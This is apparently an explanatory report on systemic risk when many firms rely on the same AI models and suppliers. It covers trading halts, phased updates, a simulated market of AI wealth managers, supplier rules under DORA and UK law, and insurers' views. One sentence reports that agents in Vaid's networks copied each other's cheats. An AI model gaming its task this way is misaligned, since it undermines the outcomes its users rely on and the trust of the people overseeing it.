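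Regulators rarely know a network that well, so they set requirements partly by how much damage a failure would do. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists existing tools, including extra capital for systemically important banks and a countercyclical buffer, which banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones. Extra capital can make loans more expensive, and it creates an incentive to move lending to firms with lighter rules. Most of these tools apply to banks, and the EU was still developing its framework for other financial firms when the report appeared.

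A larger buffer of the same kind doesn't protect against a common cause of failure. If a hospital's diesel is contaminated, a bigger tank won't help, and the hospital needs batteries instead. For a company that relies on AI, the equivalent is being able to do its most important work without any model, which means paying people to keep up skills they seldom use.

Barriers remove the links through which failures spread, but components also use those links to help each other. Suppose a train crash injures 300 people in the city with ten hospitals. Each hospital has 40 free beds, so together they have room for everyone. If the city had divided them into two groups of five that never exchange patients, the group nearest the crash would have 200 beds and would turn 100 people away. The division would be worthwhile if the patients carried a dangerous infection. The same trade-off applies to AI agents.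 Isolating the agents in Vaid's networks would have stopped them from copying each other's cheats, but it would also have blocked the warnings that reduced cheating.

A barrier that closes only in an emergency keeps most of the benefit of the links between systems. A power grid, for example, can split into self-sufficient islands. But a faulty barrier may go unnoticed until the emergency, as Microsoft found in November 2026 when safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed.

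### Slower updates and trading halts

Phased updates limit how many components a defect can reach before someone notices it. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a random 1 percent of the 8.5 million affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted phased releases for such files.

Phasing delays updates, which matters most for security fixes. Suppose that 1 update in 10,000 has a disastrous fault, that a one-day pause after the first 1 percent of installations always reveals it, and that a crash and a successful attack do equal damage. The pause is then worthwhile only if an unpatched machine has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being successfully attacked that day. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, waiting could do more harm than good. Phasing also does little against faults that take months to appear. The bug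 behind Microsoft's November outage had been in its servers since July, and few companies would spread a release over four months.

In financial markets, a trading halt gives people time to work out whether a falling price is justified. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash came just before futures prices began to recover. Cecchetti and colleagues report that halts can reduce volatility once they begin, but also cite evidence that prices swing much more as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. A poorly designed halt can also push trading to another country. Pauses by individual trading firms can also do damage, as they did in the Flash Crash.

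### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

Spreading a large sale over several days is a gentler way to slow selling. In October 2026, Kohli tested this and several other measures in a simulated market where AI agents manage clients' savings.

The market has 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from blocks of real price data for large US companies between 1990 and 2022. In the standard case, agents manage 5 percent of the market, and their clients are divided among five model providers in proportion to real chatbot use. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based how similar their views are on measurements of real language models.

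Each agent forms views on the shares, adjusts its client's portfolio, applies risk rules and trades immediately. Half the agents follow a volatility rule and sell shares when recent price swings become too large. Three in ten follow a loss rule and halve a client's shareholding once the portfolio is more than 15 percent below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large market move, so trading increases when prices are already unsettled.

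Selling lowers a price in proportion to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling doubles the fall. The main result is how far the agents pushed the market down in the worst five-day periods, measured as the fall exceeded only 1 percent of the time. This fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older-style automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

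Kohli then tried each measure on the same simulated price histories and clients. The table shows how much each one changed the extreme fall and clients' risk-adjusted yearly return, with margins of error in brackets.

| Measure | Extreme fall | Yearly return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
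| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Varied settings in the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Daily limit on the agents' combined trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, varied settings and daily limit | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The three measures that worked overlap, so their combined reduction was smaller than the 76 percent they would have achieved if each had kept its full effect. Combining them still has an advantage, because the daily limit applied on only 0.7 percent of days, compared with 14.6 percent when used alone. A tighter limit alone achieved a 59 percent reduction but applied on more than half of all days. Random noise backfired because agents kept acting on it, replacing their portfolios about 11 times a year at great expense.

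Varying the agents' views did not reduce the extreme falls because those views mostly lead agents to move money from one share to another. An agent that prefers share A to share B sells B to buy A, which leaves the market as a whole about where it was, whereas risk rules make agents sell everything at once.

Shared views can even slightly reduce the market's fall. Suppose the market has two shares, A and B, and risk rules trigger the sale of one unit of each. With no other trading, each price falls by √1, so the average falls by 1. Now suppose that shared views have already moved three units of money from B to A, raising A by √3 and lowering B by √3, which leaves the average unchanged. After the risk rules trigger the same sales, A has two units of net buying and B has four of net selling. A is up √2, or 1.41, and B is down √4, or 2, so the average has fallen by only 0.29. Varied views remove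 this benefit. It also depends on the square-root rule, because if price falls were proportional to sales, the average would fall by 1 in both cases.

It also depends on what the agents disagree about. Each client in this model has a target for the share of their portfolio held in stocks, between 30 and 90 percent, and their agent's views mainly affect which stocks they hold. Ross and colleagues' traders could trade only one asset, so a false story that they all believed moved the entire market. When Kohli gave every agent a falsely pessimistic signal for five days, the simulated market also fell, by about 1.2 percent with five unequal providers and 1.3 percent with ten equal ones. Agents' views can cause a market-wide fall if they become pessimistic about all stocks at once, and adding providers does not help if they all receive the same false signal.

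Having more providers did reduce the market's fall when the signal reached only one of them. The market fell 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of the agents, 0.67 percent if it served 40 percent, and 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. But ten providers also give an attacker ten places to break in. If each provider is equally likely to be breached, a market with more providers falls more often but by less each time.

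Varied settings worked well partly because the standard settings were so uniform. The volatility target rises in proportion to the client's share of stocks, so the rules for cautious and bold clients start selling at about the same point, when market volatility passes roughly 20 percent a year. Trading more slowly does little to change that signal. The loss rule already takes effect at different times for different clients. A client with 90 percent in stocks reaches a 15 percent loss when the market has fallen about 17 percent, while one with 60 percent in stocks reaches it after a fall of 25 percent. But each sale is large, so it does less damage if the agent spreads it over several days.

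Separate runs fit this explanation. When all agents had only the volatility rule, varying their settings reduced the extreme fall by 65 percent, while spreading their trades reduced it by 19 percent. When they had only the loss rule, spreading trades reduced the fall by 34 percent. Varying settings reduced it by 8 percent, which could be due to chance. Real wealth managers probably differ from one another more than those in the standard case, so requiring them to vary their settings might achieve less than the table suggests.

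Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points without the combined measures and by 2.5 points (plus or minus 2.6) with them. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents did not make the market's lowest point lower, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached it.

The combined measures reduced extreme falls by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, but all 14 used the same basic model. That model has no investors who deliberately buy when the agents are forced to sell, or who sell ahead of them. The simulation also imposed each measure on all the agents. A real wealth manager that sold immediately while its rivals waited might get better prices for its own clients, so voluntary restraint might not last. The same conflict arose between banks that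 each preferred the common portfolio.

### Finding shared exposure

A dependency map records which suppliers, models and data sources a firm relies on, including those its suppliers rely on. It can reveal, for example, that two AI products run in the same data centre. Maps go out of date whenever a supplier changes its own suppliers, and a map of a whole industry would help an attacker find the component whose failure would do the most damage. Maps also can't show that two unrelated models make the same mistakes, so finding that out requires testing the models and comparing their answers. To check whether banks hold similar portfolios, a regulator could use a measure such as Beale and colleagues' distance between banks' holdings.

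Joint stress tests can expose plans that work for each firm but not for all of them. Suppose three AI providers each serve a third of all demand and can handle 20 percent more. One customer tests its plan to switch providers, and the test succeeds. But if a provider fails and all its customers switch, each of the other two must handle 50 percent more and becomes overloaded. Only a test that moves all the customers together would reveal this. Such tests are expensive, and rivals must share plans they would rather keep private.

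An audit of correlation alone can also miss the danger, because traders who move together do little harm if their trades are small. Kohli ran 240 simulated markets under widely varied conditions and checked which figures from the first half of a run predicted extreme falls in the second. Provider concentration explained none of the variation between markets, and the correlation between agents' trades explained about 1 percent. An index that combined the swings in the agents' total trading, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent.

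Supervisors could collect the totals without seeing anyone's account. Each wealth manager would scale its clients' trades to a typical size of 1, and supervisors would receive only the sum across all firms, with random noise added. If a million clients trade independently, purchases and sales largely cancel, and the sum is typically about 1,000, the square root of a million. If the correlation between any two clients' trades is 0.3, the sum is typically about 550,000. The noise needed to hide any one client would barely change a sum that large.

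### Binding rules for suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, assess whether they depend too heavily on one, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. EU supervisors also designate the suppliers most critical to finance, and can inspect them and fine them for failing to cooperate. The supervisors' safety recommendations don't bind a supplier directly, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using a supplier that ignores them. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer.

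DORA covers digital and data services generally, and supervisors must consider the systemic impact of a supplier's failure when they decide whether the supplier is critical. Cecchetti and colleagues read the act too narrowly when they state in a footnote that it covers critical suppliers only for cloud computing and doesn't contemplate the systemic risks those suppliers create. Their complaint has some force, though. DORA is mainly about keeping services running and secure, so it offers little protection against two AI models that both stay online and make the same bad decision.

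The UK has a similar system under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Rules in force since January 2025 require suppliers, once designated, to manage risks to their services, test their resilience and report serious incidents.

### Proposals from officials and insurers

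Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. The report's proposals have no legal force. The researchers think existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them for the speed and scale of AI. Banks might need more capital and cash, with an extra requirement for any bank that uses AI imprudently. Markets might need broader and more frequent trading halts, and central banks might need to lend to more kinds of institution at short notice. The researchers are less confident that existing rules can deal with the concentration of AI providers or the similarity of their models.

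They also suggest labels on financial products that use AI, and rules that would make AI providers bear some of the losses they cause. Such rules would give providers a reason to prevent shared faults, but the researchers acknowledge that they require much clearer law on who is responsible when an AI system does harm. They do not estimate how much any of these measures would reduce risk.

Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors build their own AI systems, ideally with pooled resources, so that they depend less on commercial tools. Pooling would save money, but a blind spot in the shared system could affect every supervisor that used it.

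The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, can't make binding rules either. Its recent work on AI has focused on monitoring. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, with gaps in their data and no common definitions. Regulators will have trouble setting limits on shared dependencies until they can measure them consistently.

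Insurers depend on their customers not all making claims at once. Correlation between claims, like correlation between loan defaults, does not change the average annual loss but makes bad years much worse, so an insurer needs far more capital to cover those years.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The report distinguishes concentration, where organisations rely on the same provider, from correlation, where different systems fail in similar ways. It also sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. The other extreme is systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance, and the largest of these may need joint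 public and private schemes like those for terrorism.

Zurich recommends that organisations map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override those systems or work without them. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives. They did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what those failures cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

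The report's most useful suggestion is to treat higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as warnings that insurers may no longer consider a risk manageable. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI and were not adding exclusions. This is mildly reassuring, although insurers have little more data on joint AI failures than anyone else.

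### The case for standardisation

One well-maintained component can be safer than several neglected ones. Suppose ten organisations each run their own program, and each program has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. Together they can expect 0.2 failures a year. If they paid for one shared program instead, better testing might reduce the chance of failure to 0.1 percent, though all ten would then fail together. Counting each organisation's failure separately, they could expect 0.01 failures a year, a twentieth as many. The shared program is the better choice unless losing all ten at once is more than about 200 times as bad as losing one. Losing ten emergency services at once could be that bad, but losing ten office calendars almost certainly isn't.

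Standardisation also spreads corrections. An engineer who finds a flaw in a shared program can fix it once for everyone, while ten separate programs need ten investigations, and the least careful organisation may never do one. An AI developer can likewise change a model on its own servers for all its customers in a day, but it cannot update copies that people have downloaded. Shared updates deliver faults just as quickly, and they cannot repair a fault that prevents machines from receiving them, as happened to many of CrowdStrike's customers.

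AI-written software may lose the benefits of both shared and separately written code. A company can now ask a coding agent to write its own version of a program instead of taking one from a shared library. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62 percent had security flaws and the models made broadly the same mistakes. If many companies replaced a well-tested library with code like that, each would have to maintain its own version, and an attacker could still use similar methods against all of them.

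Organisations can also standardise the connections between components while varying the components. If different AI models accept the same requests and return answers in the same format, a customer can switch quickly when one fails. The format is also a shared dependency, but it is much simpler than a model and easier to test thoroughly. For work that must never stop, such as dispatching ambulances, the backup should be able to run without any AI model, even if it is slower and handles only the most urgent calls.
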